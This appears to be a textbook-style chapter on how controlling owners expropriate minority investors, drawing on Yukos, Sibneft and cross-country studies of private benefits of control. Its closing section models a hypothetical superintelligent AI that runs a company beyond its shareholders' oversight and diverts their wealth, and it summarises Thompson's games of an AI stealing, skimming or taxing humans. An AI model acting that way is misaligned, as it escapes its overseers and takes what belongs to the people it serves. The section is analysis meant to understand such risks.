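Khodorkovsky acquired Yukos through his bank, Menatep. In the mid-1990s the Russian government borrowed from bankers and offered shares in its largest companies as security. Guriev and Rachinsky (2006) write in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* that the government never intended to repay, and that the banker who ran each auction awarded the shares to himself for slightly more than a very low minimum price. *Yukos Oil*, a Columbia Business School case study by Yousef-Martinek, Minder and Rabimov (2003), puts the price of Yukos at $400 million. By 1997 Menatep held 90% of the shares. Khodorkovsky defended the price by pointing out that he had also taken on $3 billion of debt.

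Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, admit that they had supported rapid privatisation, but argue in hindsight that it is likely to lead to massive self-dealing by managers and controlling owners unless a country already has good ways to control such self-dealing.

Most of the self-dealing at Yukos took place between the company and its oil-producing subsidiaries, which had their own listed shares and minority investors. Yukos bought the subsidiaries' oil below the market price and resold it, a practice called transfer pricing. If Yukos owned half of a subsidiary, Menatep's 90% of Yukos would give it an indirect 45% stake in the subsidiary. Underpaying for oil by $10 would then cost Menatep $4.50 through the subsidiary and bring it $9 through Yukos.

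The owners used their own Yukos shares as security for loans from Western banks in 1997 and 1998. When the government defaulted, Menatep lost heavily on Russian treasury bills, failed to repay three of these lenders and collapsed. The lenders were left holding Yukos shares. The owners then stripped the subsidiaries even more heavily. Yukos offered to exchange the shares of the subsidiaries' minority investors at absurdly low valuations, and the subsidiaries issued large blocks of new shares to offshore companies. Investors who wanted to object learned at the last minute that the shareholders' meeting had moved 300 miles away.

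By the summer of 1999, disgusted foreign investors were selling their Yukos shares. The Moscow brokerage Troika Dialog called the company a "corporate governance nightmare" and ranked it last in its annual survey of Russian companies.

### What changed, and when

The first reforms came soon afterwards. Yukos formed an alliance with Schlumberger, a large oil-services company, which supplied a finance chief to introduce American accounting rules. Well-known Western directors joined a smaller board, on which managers kept only three seats. A new governance charter required holders of 75% of the shares plus one to approve new share issues.

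Investors were largely unimpressed, partly because the managers still held more than 75% of the shares and could pass any issue they liked. In 2001 Yukos went further. It approved its first dividend that June, began to publish quarterly accounts and arranged for its shares to trade in the United States as depositary receipts. In 2002 it disclosed who its owners were and that Khodorkovsky held 36%.

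| When | What was happening | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Owners use shares as security for loans | High of $6.50 |
| After August 1998 | Default, and collapse of Menatep | Below $1 |
| 1999 | Yukos strips and absorbs its subsidiaries | Whole company worth under $200 million |
| End of 2000 | First reforms in place | About $2 |
| Summer 2003 | Dividends, quarterly accounts, known owners | About $10 |

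Yukos paid a $400 million dividend in 2002, a yield of 2%, which implies that the company was worth about $20 billion, or a hundred times its value at its low in 1999. Durnev and Fauver (2008), in *Stealing from Thieves*, give only a tenfold rise between 1998 and 2003, largely because the shares still had much further to fall in 1998. Some of the hundredfold rise also isn't new value, because by 2003 a Yukos share included oil that had belonged partly to the subsidiaries' minority investors in 1997.

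### How much was just the oil price?

Oil rose from $10 a barrel in early 1999 to $28 a year later, and during 1999 Yukos cut its production cost from $9.50 a barrel to $5.50. On those figures, its margin on an exported barrel, before transport and export taxes, rose from 50 cents to $22.50. Almost any Russian oil company would have become worth far more, regardless of how its controller behaved.

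But the price of oil does not explain the timing very well. Oil was expensive for most of 2000, yet Yukos shares stood at only $2 at the end of that year. They then rose fivefold while oil stayed in roughly the same range. The Russian stock market more than tripled over the same period, so most of that rise was not specific to Yukos. Yukos still outperformed the market by around half, perhaps because investors were rewarding the reforms.

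Expensive oil could also have changed the controller's conduct. In the model that Friedman and colleagues use, a controller takes less when the money he leaves in the company earns a higher return, and a field that earns $22.50 a barrel is a better investment than one that earns 50 cents. This explains why he would stop stripping assets, but not why he would hire foreign directors and publish quarterly accounts.

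### From buying shares to selling them

The change makes more sense given that the owners were buying shares in 1999. They wanted the subsidiaries' minority shares and the Yukos shares that the foreign banks were getting rid of, and a terrible reputation made both cheap. Treating investors honestly would have raised the price.

By early 2000, Yukos's controlling owners had most of the subsidiaries' stock. Once Yukos owned a subsidiary outright, underpaying it for oil gained the owners nothing, because they now had the same stake in both companies. A low share price no longer helped them, either. Institutional Investor's *Russian evolution* describes how Khodorkovsky turned to raising Yukos's market value after absorbing the subsidiaries in late 1999, and planned to list the company in New York and sell a small part of the owners' stake.

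This is close to Gomes's model, in which a founder treats minority investors well because she still has shares to sell. It also explains why the owners would bind themselves in advance with the 75% rule. They accepted the rule when they held more than three quarters of Yukos, so it did not yet constrain them. After they put 10% of the company into a pension fund for employees and their own holding fell to 61%, the other shareholders could together block a new issue that would dilute them.

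The owners' buyout of the old minority investors explains why the stripping ended, but not why Yukos later became more open. Diverting $10 from Yukos itself would have gained the owners $1 before costs when they held 90% of the shares, and $3.90 when they held 61%. Their incentive to divert money therefore grew as they sold shares. Yet Yukos disclosed more over the same period, as one would expect if the owners wanted a good price for the rest of their shares.

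Bernard Black, who co-wrote the study of privatisation, tried to measure how much Russian investors would pay for better conduct. He took 21 companies that a Moscow investment bank had ranked for governance in 1999, and compared the rankings with a second bank's estimates of the ratio of each company's market value to the value of a Western company with the same assets. The correlation between the ranking and the logarithm of this ratio was 0.90. A ranking one standard deviation better went with a ratio about eight times as high, and the gap between the worst and best ranks implied a difference of several hundred times. In Durnev and Kim's international data, a one standard deviation improvement in governance added about 9% to Tobin's Q.

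Black himself called the test crude. It covered 21 companies at a single date, a year after a financial collapse, and did not adjust for industry, debt or business quality. The analysts who ranked the companies also knew their share prices, so a 95% fall in a company's shares may have lowered their opinion of its management. Still, a relationship that strong is unlikely to be due to chance, and even an effect much smaller than eightfold could give an owner with billions of dollars' worth of shares a strong reason to reform.

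### Did Yukos need the money?

If controlling owners treat minority investors well because they need outside capital, companies that can finance themselves should treat them worst. Yukos did roughly the reverse, since it was most predatory when it was short of cash and became open after high oil prices had made it rich enough to pay large dividends.

In the argument's defense, nobody would have funded a Russian company in early 1999 whatever its controller did, so there was nothing to gain by behaving well until the market reopened. The earlier calculation with a frozen capital market gives the same result. But what Yukos did after the market reopened was mostly useful to people selling existing shares. Its depositary receipts were of the simplest type, which cannot raise new money for the company. Investors could also get Yukos shares through exchangeable bonds, which holders can swap for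 shares that already exist.

The best evidence that Yukos needed capital is its April 2003 announcement that it would buy its rival Sibneft, partly with its own shares. A company that pays in shares is effectively raising outside capital, and a high share price makes the purchase cheaper. But Yukos had already made its main reforms by then.

Khodorkovsky's explanation was that he had considered investor relations and corporate governance less important until "it hit us over the head, hard, and we realized we were wrong". This is compatible with almost any of the motives above. A lesser reason was that President Vladimir Putin's tax cuts reduced the incentive to sell oil cheaply to offshore firms, which, according to Institutional Investor, companies had done partly to avoid taxes on revenue. Another was that foreign funds had begun to organise, and some, like Hermitage, campaigned in the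 press.

Three other Russian companies help to separate the motives:

- Wimm-Bill-Dann made juice and dairy products. According to Guriev and Rachinsky, its founders began in 1992 with a $50,000 loan and a leased production line, went on to take over 14 plants, and sold shares on the New York Stock Exchange in 2002. This is the sort of company the need-for-capital argument describes, with a business to build and little money of its own.
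- The owners of the oil company TNK wanted a buyer. In 1999 they used a bankruptcy sale to take the best oil-producing subsidiary of Sidanco, a company in which BP had bought a 10% stake for $571 million. They later gave it back in a settlement. In 2003 BP agreed to pay them $6.75 billion for half of a joint company.
- Surgutneftegaz, another large oil producer, did not reform. Its head, Vladimir Bogdanov, had obtained a stake in the company he already ran. It went more than ten years without publishing international accounts and did not disclose who ultimately controlled it. When it finally published such accounts in 2013, they showed roughly $30 billion in cash and deposits.

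Surgutneftegaz is the strongest Russian evidence for the need-for-capital argument, because it had no use for investors' money and made little effort to please them. But its managers were not trying to sell the company either, so Gomes's explanation fits equally well. TNK and Yukos are harder to explain. Their owners had openly expropriated other investors, yet within about four years investors had come back in large numbers. If the Brandts could count on investors to return like this, they would steal their 60 first and then hire foreign directors to win investors back.

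### The owners' other reason to want foreigners

Russian controllers also had to worry about losing their companies to the government. In a July 2003 poll that Guriev and Rachinsky cite, 88% of Russians thought that all large fortunes had been made illegally, and 77% wanted to revise the privatisations fully or in part. The obvious solution was to sell a large stake to a reputable foreign company, because foreigners were more popular than Russian tycoons and their governments would object if Russia expropriated them. Owners could get a better price by first making the company transparent than by selling early, but this took years and gave the state more time to take the company.

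A wish for protection fits the later reforms better than the earlier ones. Khodorkovsky took his first steps before anyone knew what Putin would be like as president. On July 28, 2000, Putin offered to leave the leading tycoons' property alone as long as they paid their taxes and did not use their political power against him. The American depositary receipts, the disclosure of the owners and the 2003 talks with American oil companies about a large stake all came after that. To an outside investor, a wish for protection would look the same as a wish for capital, but it doesn't go away when the company has plenty of cash.

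Openness did not protect Yukos from the state. In 2003 Khodorkovsky openly criticised corruption in Putin's administration and supported opposition parties and independent media. Police arrested him that October. In December the tax ministry alleged that Yukos had concealed at least $5 billion in taxes, and further claims followed. Yukos put its total tax burden for 2002 at 111% of its declared revenue. The claims had some basis, because Yukos had routed sales through low-tax regions, but the Council of Europe described a coordinated attack by the state. The government auctioned the main oil-producing subsidiary, Yuganskneftegaz, to an unknown firm that the state oil company Rosneft promptly took over.

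When Guriev and Rachinsky wrote, Yukos shares were trading at about a fifth of their earlier price, although oil was at a record high. An investor who bought at $10 because Khodorkovsky had started treating investors fairly may have judged him correctly and still lost most of the money. The fall of Yukos is therefore not evidence that a reputation among investors fails to restrain a controller, but it means nobody will ever know whether his restraint would have lasted after he sold what he wanted to sell.

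The English Commercial Court's *Hulley v Russia* (2026) records that the claimants in the main arbitration are the former majority shareholders, not those outside investors. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final challenge to their $50 billion award in October 2025 (AP, 2025), and they are still trying to collect it, most recently in England. Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* reports that the Court of Appeal there has ordered Russia to post nearly £1 million in security while it appeals.

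### When honest accounts are dangerous

If officials can take whatever profits they can see, good accounts help them as much as they help investors. Durnev and Fauver quote Boris Jordan, a Moscow investment banker in the 1990s, who said that even well-run, profitable companies avoided international audits because the government would take their profits. The mafia could also buy companies' confidential tax filings from corrupt officials.

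Suppose Norvale earns 100, and officials leave a company alone if it reports a profit of 50 but take 80 from one that reports 100. If Norvale reports everything, 20 is left: 6 for the Brandts and 14 for the minority investors. If the family instead hides 50 in Brandt Haulage at a cost of 5, the minority investors get 35 and the family gets 60. The minority investors are better off when the family steals half the profit, so they have little reason to pay extra for openness, and the family has little reason to offer it.

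Durnev and Fauver build a model on this idea and test it with governance scores, disclosure ratings and a World Bank survey of businesses, covering more than 80 countries. Companies had weaker governance and disclosed less where governments were more predatory. In those countries, better governance also added less to a company's value, or nothing, and a company's own characteristics explained less of how it was governed. That last finding is a problem for the need-for-capital argument. Durnev and Kim had found that a need for outside money mattered most where the law was weak, but in many of the same countries a predatory state seems to weaken that effect.

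These are comparisons across countries, and a government that robs companies usually also runs bad courts, so it is hard to tell which makes companies secretive. The attack on Yukos is a cleaner test because it changed investors' beliefs about one government within a few months, while Russian courts stayed much the same. Goriaev and Sonin (2005), as described by Durnev and Fauver, found that the shares of other Russian companies reacted to the news, and that more transparent companies lost more. Investors apparently expected the state to go next for the companies whose money was easiest to find. Transparent companies may also have had more foreign shareholders who were quick to sell, which would explain part of the pattern.

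A controller who expects the state to take his company also has two reasons to strip its assets first. He has less to lose by cheating investors when his dealings with them may soon end, as in the repeated-dealing example, and officials have a harder time reaching whatever he moves abroad.

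## What do the press, tax enforcement and social norms add?

Tax inspectors, newspaper editors and neighbors can all make trouble for a controller, even one who no longer needs money from investors. Officials who collect only the tax a company owes may discourage a controlling family from overpaying its own haulage firm, because the overpayment also reduces the company's taxable profit. Officials who seize whatever profits they can see instead give the controller a reason to hide money. It is hard to tell whether these pressures restrain controllers without some measure of what controllers take in different countries, and one of the best comes from the prices at which they sell their controlling stakes.

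### What buyers pay for control

In January 1999 Sami and Yuli Ofer bought 53% of Israel Corporation from the Eisenberg family for 508 shekels a share. After the announcement, the shares traded on the stock exchange at 363. The brothers would receive no larger dividend per share than other shareholders, so they must have expected control to bring them other benefits. They paid 40% above the market price for 53% of the shares, which values control at 21% of the company's equity.

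The method uses the price after the announcement because investors then know who the new controller is. If they expect him to run the company better, everyone's shares rise, and only the remaining difference reflects private benefits.

Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, applied this method to 412 sales between 1990 and 2000. Their 2004 version uses 393 sales in 39 countries. Chicago Booth's summary of that version, *The Value of Control*, reports that control was worth 14% of a company's equity on average. Country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil, and were 3% or less in the United States and Britain. The value can be negative because control of a failing company may be a burden, and many of the Japanese deals put new money into companies in distress.

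Overpayment doesn't seem to explain the high prices, since the buyers' own shares should then have fallen when they announced the deals. They rose by an average of 0.5%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Takeover rules are a better reason for caution, because they limit which sales can be used. In Britain, anyone who buys 30% of a company has to offer the other shareholders the same price, so Dyck and Zingales used only smaller British blocks. These give their owners less control than the Ofers got, which may explain some of Britain's low figure.

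### Newspapers and tax offices compared with the law

Dyck and Zingales then examined which features of a country are associated with a low value of control. The table shows the results from the 2002 version for each feature separately, adjusted for differences between the companies and deals.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in the value of control (percentage points of equity) |
|---|---|
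| Tax compliance | −10.7 |
| Quality of accounting standards | −8.0 |
| Law enforcement | −6.8 |
| Newspaper circulation per person | −5.8 |
| Competition between companies | −5.5 |
| Shareholders' rights on paper | −3.8 |

When the features were combined in one calculation, newspaper circulation and tax compliance were the only ones that remained statistically significant, and the legal measures lost their significance. Countries with English-derived law also lost their advantage over others once the calculation included these two measures.

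Courts may still matter. Countries with good courts usually also have widely read newspapers and honest taxpayers, and 39 countries are too few to separate their effects reliably. When such features overlap, the one measured most accurately tends to show the strongest effect. Courts may also restrain owners partly through the press and tax enforcement, since a tax office needs judges to enforce its claims and a newspaper needs them to throw out a tycoon's libel suit. Dyck and Zingales conclude only that an exclusive focus on the law is wrong. In *International private benefits of control*, Nguyen and Liu (2011) found that investor protection was still associated with lower private benefits between 1999 and 2007, and that private benefits had fallen over time.

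Newspaper circulation is an especially rough measure because it rises with income and schooling and doesn't show whether a paper would print a story that embarrassed its owner.

### Whom does a controller fear?

Suppose a newspaper reports that Norvale overpays Brandt Haulage. Investors may then refuse to buy Norvale's shares, but this hurts the Brandt family only if it wants to sell shares or raise money. A regulator who had ignored the haulage contract may have to act once politicians and voters know about it. The family may also care what its friends and relatives think of the report, even if Norvale never needs another investor.

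Directors of the American retailer Sears appear to have responded to public embarrassment. After losing a shareholder vote against Sears's management, the shareholder activist Robert Monks paid for a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* that named the directors and called them the company's "non-performing assets". The directors then adopted all the changes he had proposed. They may also have worried about being offered fewer seats on other boards. In Hong Kong, securities regulators' main sanction against companies that broke the listing rules was to publish their names.

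Press exposure deters misconduct only if the audience disapproves of it. The economist Eugene Fama argued that managers behave well because they care what future employers will think of them. According to Chicago Booth, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales reply that this depends on who those future employers or partners are. If the Brandts' next partner will be a quarry owner who cheats his own minority investors, he may even think better of them after reading an article about the haulage bills.

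The press also has to be willing to print the story. A controller can buy a newspaper or threaten to withdraw his advertising. Mexico's Ricardo Salinas Pliego, for example, controlled a television broadcaster. Where a few business families own most of the media, high circulation may do more to protect those families than their minority investors.

### Hermitage's campaigns in Russia

Investors can get around a captured press by going to newspapers abroad. Hermitage, an investment fund that held shares in Russian companies, publicised those companies' abuses in the British and American press. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, studied corporate governance violations in Russia from 1999 to 2002. They found that the fund's lobbying increased coverage in those newspapers, and that more coverage made a company more likely to reverse the violation.

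The press's effect is hard to measure because coverage depends on the abuse. A shocking share issue gets more articles than a slightly inflated invoice, but a regulator might have blocked it without any press coverage. In that case, comparing well-covered and poorly covered abuses would overstate the press's effect. The comparison could also understate it, because owners fight hardest to keep the largest gains.

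Dyck and colleagues therefore used differences in coverage that came from which companies Hermitage held at the start of the period. Suppose two Russian companies try the same unfair share issue, and Hermitage owns shares in only one of them. That company will get more bad press, for a reason unrelated to how unfair the issue was. To take invented numbers, suppose abuses at companies in the portfolio attract five articles on average and companies reverse 36% of those abuses, while abuses elsewhere attract one article and companies reverse 24%. Four extra articles then go with 12 more reversals per 100 abuses, or three per article. Dyck and colleagues still found an effect of coverage with this kind of test.

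Because the test uses the portfolio from the start of the period, Hermitage could not have bought the shares in response to an abuse. But the test is valid only if the fund's holdings affected reversals through the press alone. As a shareholder, Hermitage could also sue, vote and complain to officials. It might also have preferred companies whose owners it expected to give in. Either would make the estimated effect of press coverage too large.

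The campaigns seem to have worked partly by damaging companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing Russian regulators to act. A damaged reputation matters most to owners who want something from foreigners, as the owners of Yukos did in those years. Regulators can also restrain owners who want nothing from foreigners, but only while the government is willing to let foreign newspapers embarrass it.

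### Why a tax office cares about haulage bills

A state that taxes profits at 20% resembles a shareholder with a fifth of the company and no vote. Desai, Dyck and Zingales call the state the largest minority shareholder in almost all corporations (*Theft and Taxes*, 2005). When the Brandts shift 100 of Norvale's profit to a haulage firm in a tax haven, the state loses 20. The other shareholders lose 56, their 70% share of the 80 that would have remained after tax.

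The tax office is also better placed than those shareholders to act. A small shareholder who investigates the haulage contract pays the whole cost and gets a tiny fraction of any money recovered, so each waits for someone else to do it. An inspector can demand the records, and may sensibly spend 50 to recover 20 if other companies hear about the case and pay what they owe. President William Taft used a similar argument when he defended America's first federal corporate tax in 1909. He said that auditing companies to tax them would be "a long step toward that supervisory control of corporations" that might prevent abuses.

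However, the tax office's interests match those of minority investors only when the taking reduces tax. If Brandt Haulage is in the same country as Norvale and pays the same 20% tax rate, moving profit from one to the other does not reduce the state's revenue, so an inspector has little reason to object. He also has little reason to object to a dilutive share issue, which reduces minority investors' stake in the company without changing its taxable profit. Tax enforcement therefore protects minority investors best against the transfer of profits to tax havens, which was a common method of expropriation in Russia.

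### When a tax makes taking worse

A profit tax also gives the controller a new reason to divert money, because it reduces what he gets from leaving the money in the company. Desai and colleagues weigh this against the benefit of having inspectors. As before, α is the controller's stake. Here d is the fraction of profit he diverts and t is the tax rate. Let g stand for the strength of ordinary safeguards such as courts and boards, and e for the strength of tax enforcement. The controller chooses d to make the following as large as possible:

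α(1 − t)(1 − d) + d − (g + e)d²/2

The first term is his share of the profit left after diversion and tax, the second is what he diverts, and the third is the expected cost of getting caught. The solution is

d = [1 − α(1 − t)]/(g + e)

If enforcement stays the same, a higher tax rate always increases diversion, and the increase is largest where enforcement is weak. The table applies the formula to Norvale with a profit of 100, a family stake of 30% and g = 2.

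| Tax rate | Tax enforcement (e) | Family diverts | State collects | Minority investors get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 35 | 0 | 45.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 38 | 12.4 | 34.7 |
| 20% | 1 | 25.3 | 14.9 | 41.8 |
| 20% | 3 | 15.2 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| 40% | 3 | 16.4 | 33.4 | 35.1 |

With strict enforcement and a 20% tax, the minority investors get more than they would with no tax, because the state takes only 20 of every 100 that the family stops diverting, whereas the family was taking all 100.

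Introducing a tax reduces diversion only if enforcement is strong enough, specifically if

e > αtg/(1 − α)

At a 20% tax, the threshold is only 0.17 for the Brandts but 1.6 for an owner with 80% of the company. A tax weakens the restraint that his large stake provides. With g = 2, he would divert 10% of the profit if there were no tax and 18% if there were a 20% tax that nobody enforced.

Where safeguards are very weak, raising the tax rate can reduce revenue. If g and e add up to only 1, a 20% tax on Norvale's profit of 100 raises 4.8, a 50% tax raises 7.5, and an 80% tax raises only 4.8 because the family then diverts 94% of the profit. Desai and colleagues looked for this pattern in tax changes between 1979 and 1997, and found that higher corporate tax rates increased revenue only in countries with very strong corporate governance.

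They also show that a government with no need for revenue might still want to tax profits, to give inspectors a reason to look for them. In their example, insiders own 55% of the company and the best tax rate is 17%. The tax reduces diversion only slightly, since the insiders would still divert about 90% of the profit, compared with all of it without the tax.

### The Russian crackdown of 2000

Russia in the 1990s combined high tax rates with weak enforcement, the worst combination in the model. Khodorkovsky said that as long as the tax regime was unjust, "I will try to find a way around it". At Sibneft, another oil company, top managers held more than 80% of the shares. Its production subsidiary sold oil for $2.20 a barrel, when the average price after taxes and export costs was $7.20 in Russia and $13.50 abroad. Most of Sibneft's exports went through Runicom, a trading company associated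 with Roman Abramovich, who reportedly controlled Sibneft. Sibneft reported an effective profit tax rate of 2.6%, although the official rate was 30%.

On July 28, 2000, Putin offered the tycoons his bargain over their property and released a list of the worst tax offenders that singled out Sibneft. The tax police raided its offices the next month. Sibneft soon announced that it would stop trading through Runicom. In 2001 it acquired two other trading companies, which had earned $300 million the year before, for $1,800 worth of its own shares. Its effective tax rate rose to 10.4%. It also paid its first dividends, including almost $1 billion in 2001, about two thirds of its market value before the crackdown.

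The insiders received most of that money because they owned most of the shares. An owner with 80% gives up little by paying a dividend, so the tax police only had to make hiding profits moderately dangerous for dividends to become the better choice. Sibneft was also earning far more by then because of the oil price, which could have been enough to explain the large dividends.

Desai and colleagues compared the prices of voting and nonvoting shares in the same companies to separate the effect of the crackdown from that of the oil boom. A higher oil price raises the price of both, but only the price of voting shares includes the value of control. The premium on voting shares fell by 13.7 percentage points in oil, gas and other extractive companies, where Putin concentrated his enforcement. In other companies it fell by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. A general improvement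 in Russian corporate governance should have affected both groups.

They also treated a lower reported price for crude as a sign that an oil company was hiding more profit. Komineft reported $7.60 a barrel, and Tomskneft, a subsidiary of Yukos, reported $1.10. Companies with lower reported prices had higher share returns around four enforcement actions between July 2000 and January 2001. The sample was small, but one would expect the opposite pattern if investors saw the tax police only as a cost. Direct estimates of diverted income in a large sample of Russian firms also fell as enforcement increased, both at the companies that officials had accused and at the largest firms.

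Because tax rates did not change at first, this is good evidence about enforcement. It is also some of the best evidence that a third party can restrain controllers who are already rich and whose voting control is secure. However, the owners of large oil companies were also starting to seek foreign buyers at about this time, which could also have made the value of a vote fall most in the extractive industries.

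### Inspectors who choose their targets

An inspector who can stop a controller from hiding profits can also demand a bribe to look away. Desai and colleagues think such deals have limits, because an owner who pays once has no guarantee that the official won't ask for more, and a government that lets its officials take bribes may lose the money to them. They acknowledge that their model applies less well where these limits are weak.

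Officials may also use a tax claim to destroy a political opponent, as they did at Yukos three years after the crackdown began. In the model, a threat of seizure acts like a higher tax rate, because it lowers what an owner expects to keep from honest profits. An owner with 80% of a company who faces a 20% tax and strict enforcement (g + e = 5) diverts 7.2% of the profit. If he comes to believe there is a 50% chance that the state will take the rest of his profit, he diverts 13.6%.

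The index of tax compliance that Dyck and Zingales used cannot distinguish a country whose inspectors treat everyone alike from one where owners pay out of fear. Minority investors benefit from compliance in the first country, but in the second the government may next target a company they partly own. Durnev and Fauver conclude that stricter securities laws may not improve companies' governance unless the government also stops preying on companies, and the same may be true of stricter tax collection.

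### The Scandinavian puzzle

Some controllers may refrain from expropriating minority investors because they think it is wrong. Coffee (2001), in *Do Norms Matter*, suggests that moral norms make up for gaps in the law in Scandinavia. Formal investor protection there is fairly weak, and Swedish controllers have long used shares with extra votes, yet the region has well-functioning stock markets.

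Dyck and Zingales estimated that the private benefits of control were worth about 4% of equity in countries with Scandinavian law, 6% in those with English law and 21% in those with French law. After they allowed for newspaper circulation and tax compliance, only the Scandinavian group still had significantly lower private benefits.

That leftover difference could be the effect of norms, but it also includes the effects of everything else unmeasured that distinguishes Scandinavia. Enforcement is the most troublesome possibility, because there is little of it to see when it works well. If the Brandts never overpay Brandt Haulage, nobody will sue them for it, whether they are honest or just sure they would be caught. Coffee himself made this point about New York listings, and it applies equally to Scandinavian judges and tax inspectors.

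Researchers have learned little from direct measures of norms. Coffee proposed the rate of violent crime as a rough indicator of how strongly people in a country respect norms. Dyck and Zingales found that control was worth slightly more in countries with more violent crime, but the difference was not significant. Crime rates also depend on the police, so even a clear result would not have settled whether norms matter. Private benefits of control were higher in mainly Catholic countries and lower in mainly Protestant ones, but religion is correlated with legal history and wealth.

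Dyck and Zingales also tested whether their result for tax compliance reflected honesty, using a survey that asked people in many countries how far cheating on taxes could be justified. The answers did not predict the value of control, while tax compliance still did, which suggests that tax enforcement matters more than honesty. However, the survey covered ordinary citizens, and the norms that would protect Norvale's minority investors are those of the few hundred people who control large companies.

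Shame makes it even harder to tell scruples from fear of punishment. A Swedish industrialist who loses his friends after a newspaper exposes him has been punished, even if no official was involved. He might behave well for fear of this without having any scruples, and he would then need as much watching as anyone. A controller with real scruples would leave the money alone even if nobody could ever find out, but researchers can hardly observe such cases.

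Foreign buyers provide the closest thing to a test of social norms, because they bring their habits into a country with different courts and newspapers. Buyers from countries with stronger shareholder rights than the target's country paid about 2.6% less for control, as if they expected to take less from the company. Dyck and Zingales attribute this to the law in the buyer's own country, which still binds the parent company, but norms would produce the same discount. A Danish company that takes little from its Brazilian subsidiary may do so because its managers are honest or because shareholders and tax inspectors in Denmark read its accounts.

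## What remains if AI controllers do not need human capital?

The controllers discussed so far have all been people. Suppose Norvale's shareholders hand the company to a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at almost every task. It signs the haulage contracts, chooses the kilns and prepares the accounts, and it could divert the proceeds to its own projects. The shareholders still own every share and cast every vote, but if they can't follow what the AI does or make it stop, it is the controller and they are in the position of minority investors. If such systems ran most of the economy, almost everyone with a pension would be in that position.

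This AI has no cash-flow stake, so it is more like a hired manager than like the Brandts. If shareholders could still switch it off, it would fit Fluck's model, in which managers pay out profits because they fear dismissal. The case is harder if nobody can dismiss the AI and it can fund its own growth.

People run today's AI companies, which still need enormous amounts of other people's money. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, and the Bank expects AI businesses to need even more money in 2027. This need should restrain the people who control these companies. However, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*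 (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and lenders can't punish expropriation that this opacity hides from them.

Heavy borrowing now does not protect investors later either. If everyone can foresee a time when AI-run companies will fund their own growth, there will be a last round of fundraising, and the backward reasoning about Norvale's last kiln applies. Investors who lend anyway must either expect that this time will never come or trust the law to protect them when it does.

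### What each restraint needs

| Restraint | What it needs | If the AI needs no human capital |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow stake | Shares that lose value when the controller takes | Absent unless people give the AI shares |
| Need for outside capital | A future gain from investors' money, and investors who notice taking and can refuse | Investors can refuse, but the AI loses nothing |
| Wish to sell shares at a good price | Buyers whose money the controller wants | Fails for the same reason |
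| Dividends | A controller who wants trust, or shareholders who can insist | Fails unless shareholders can insist |
| Press | Readers who can hurt the controller, or whose opinion it values | Works only through officials or the AI's own values |
| Courts and tax enforcement | Officials who can find the money and punish the taking | Works while states are stronger than the AI |
| Social norms | A controller that cares about fairness for its own sake | Could survive |

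Giving an AI controller a stake in the firm might not restrain it much. In Friedman and colleagues' model, a controller moves S = k(β − αR) to another firm, where β is the value to the controller of each unit moved, α is the controller's stake, R is the firm's return on each unit invested, and k is a constant. Suppose a firm called Norvale has 100 to invest, R is 3, and k is 40. A human controller with a 30% stake who just wants to spend the money has a β of 1 and takes only 4. An AI could probably invest the money elsewhere as well as Norvale can, so its β would be 3 and it would take 84 with the same stake. With a 60% stake it would still take 48, even though the shareholders would have given it most of the company.

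A controller that does not need outside capital has no reason to stay honest in order to attract it. In the repeated-dealing example, honesty is at least as profitable as theft if G ≤ δv/(1 − δ), where G is the net gain from theft and v is the yearly gain from investors' future funding. If v is zero, the right-hand side is zero for every δ below 1, so any theft with a positive net gain is profitable, however patient the controller is.

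If v is small but not zero, patience matters a great deal. An AI with no shares in Norvale nets 90 from a diversion of 100 that costs it 10. With δ at 0.999, human funding that brought it only 0.1 a year would be worth about 100 today, which exceeds the 90 and would deter the theft.

But shareholders' claims may grow much faster than what new investors can add. If the claims start at 100 and double every year, they are worth 102,400 after ten years. If human savings still brought the AI 10 a year, that income would be worth about 10,000 to it, even at that very high δ. So an AI that was honest while the claims were small could later gain by taking all of them.

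### Thompson's four games

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that an AI with no concern for human welfare would still usually refrain from taking everything. In his example, an AI that wants to make paperclips needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson removes people's defenses one at a time and asks when the AI would still hold back.

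**Sanctions.** The AI first chooses whether to buy the zinc, which brings it E, or steal it, which brings it S. S is larger because the AI pays nothing. If the AI steals, people choose whether to punish it. If they do nothing, they lose H. If they punish it, they recover the zinc but lose C in total, and the AI loses P. Suppose E is 10, S and H are both 100, and C is 40. People would rather lose 40 than 100, so the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If C were 120, people would not punish the theft, and the AI would steal.

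**Rivals.** Now the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other areas, and people can move some of their zinc production there. The AI can "skim", which means taking T each year and leaving people enough to make them stay. If it takes everything even once, people leave for good, and from then on it gets only s a year from what remains. Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E, so the AI never buys. It skims if

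T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

With S = 100, T = 50 and s = 20, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.625. At δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 500 to it and stealing is worth 280. People lose 50 a year when it skims. Their threat to leave an AI that steals is believable only if a rival would take less than the 100 they lose by staying, for example 60. Thompson suggests a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent.

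**A single AI.** If people have nowhere to go, they can't punish the AI. But if it takes everything this year, they have less reason to produce zinc next year. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an interest in his subjects' prosperity. The AI therefore taxes people instead of robbing them, under the same condition as with rivals. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people produce more.

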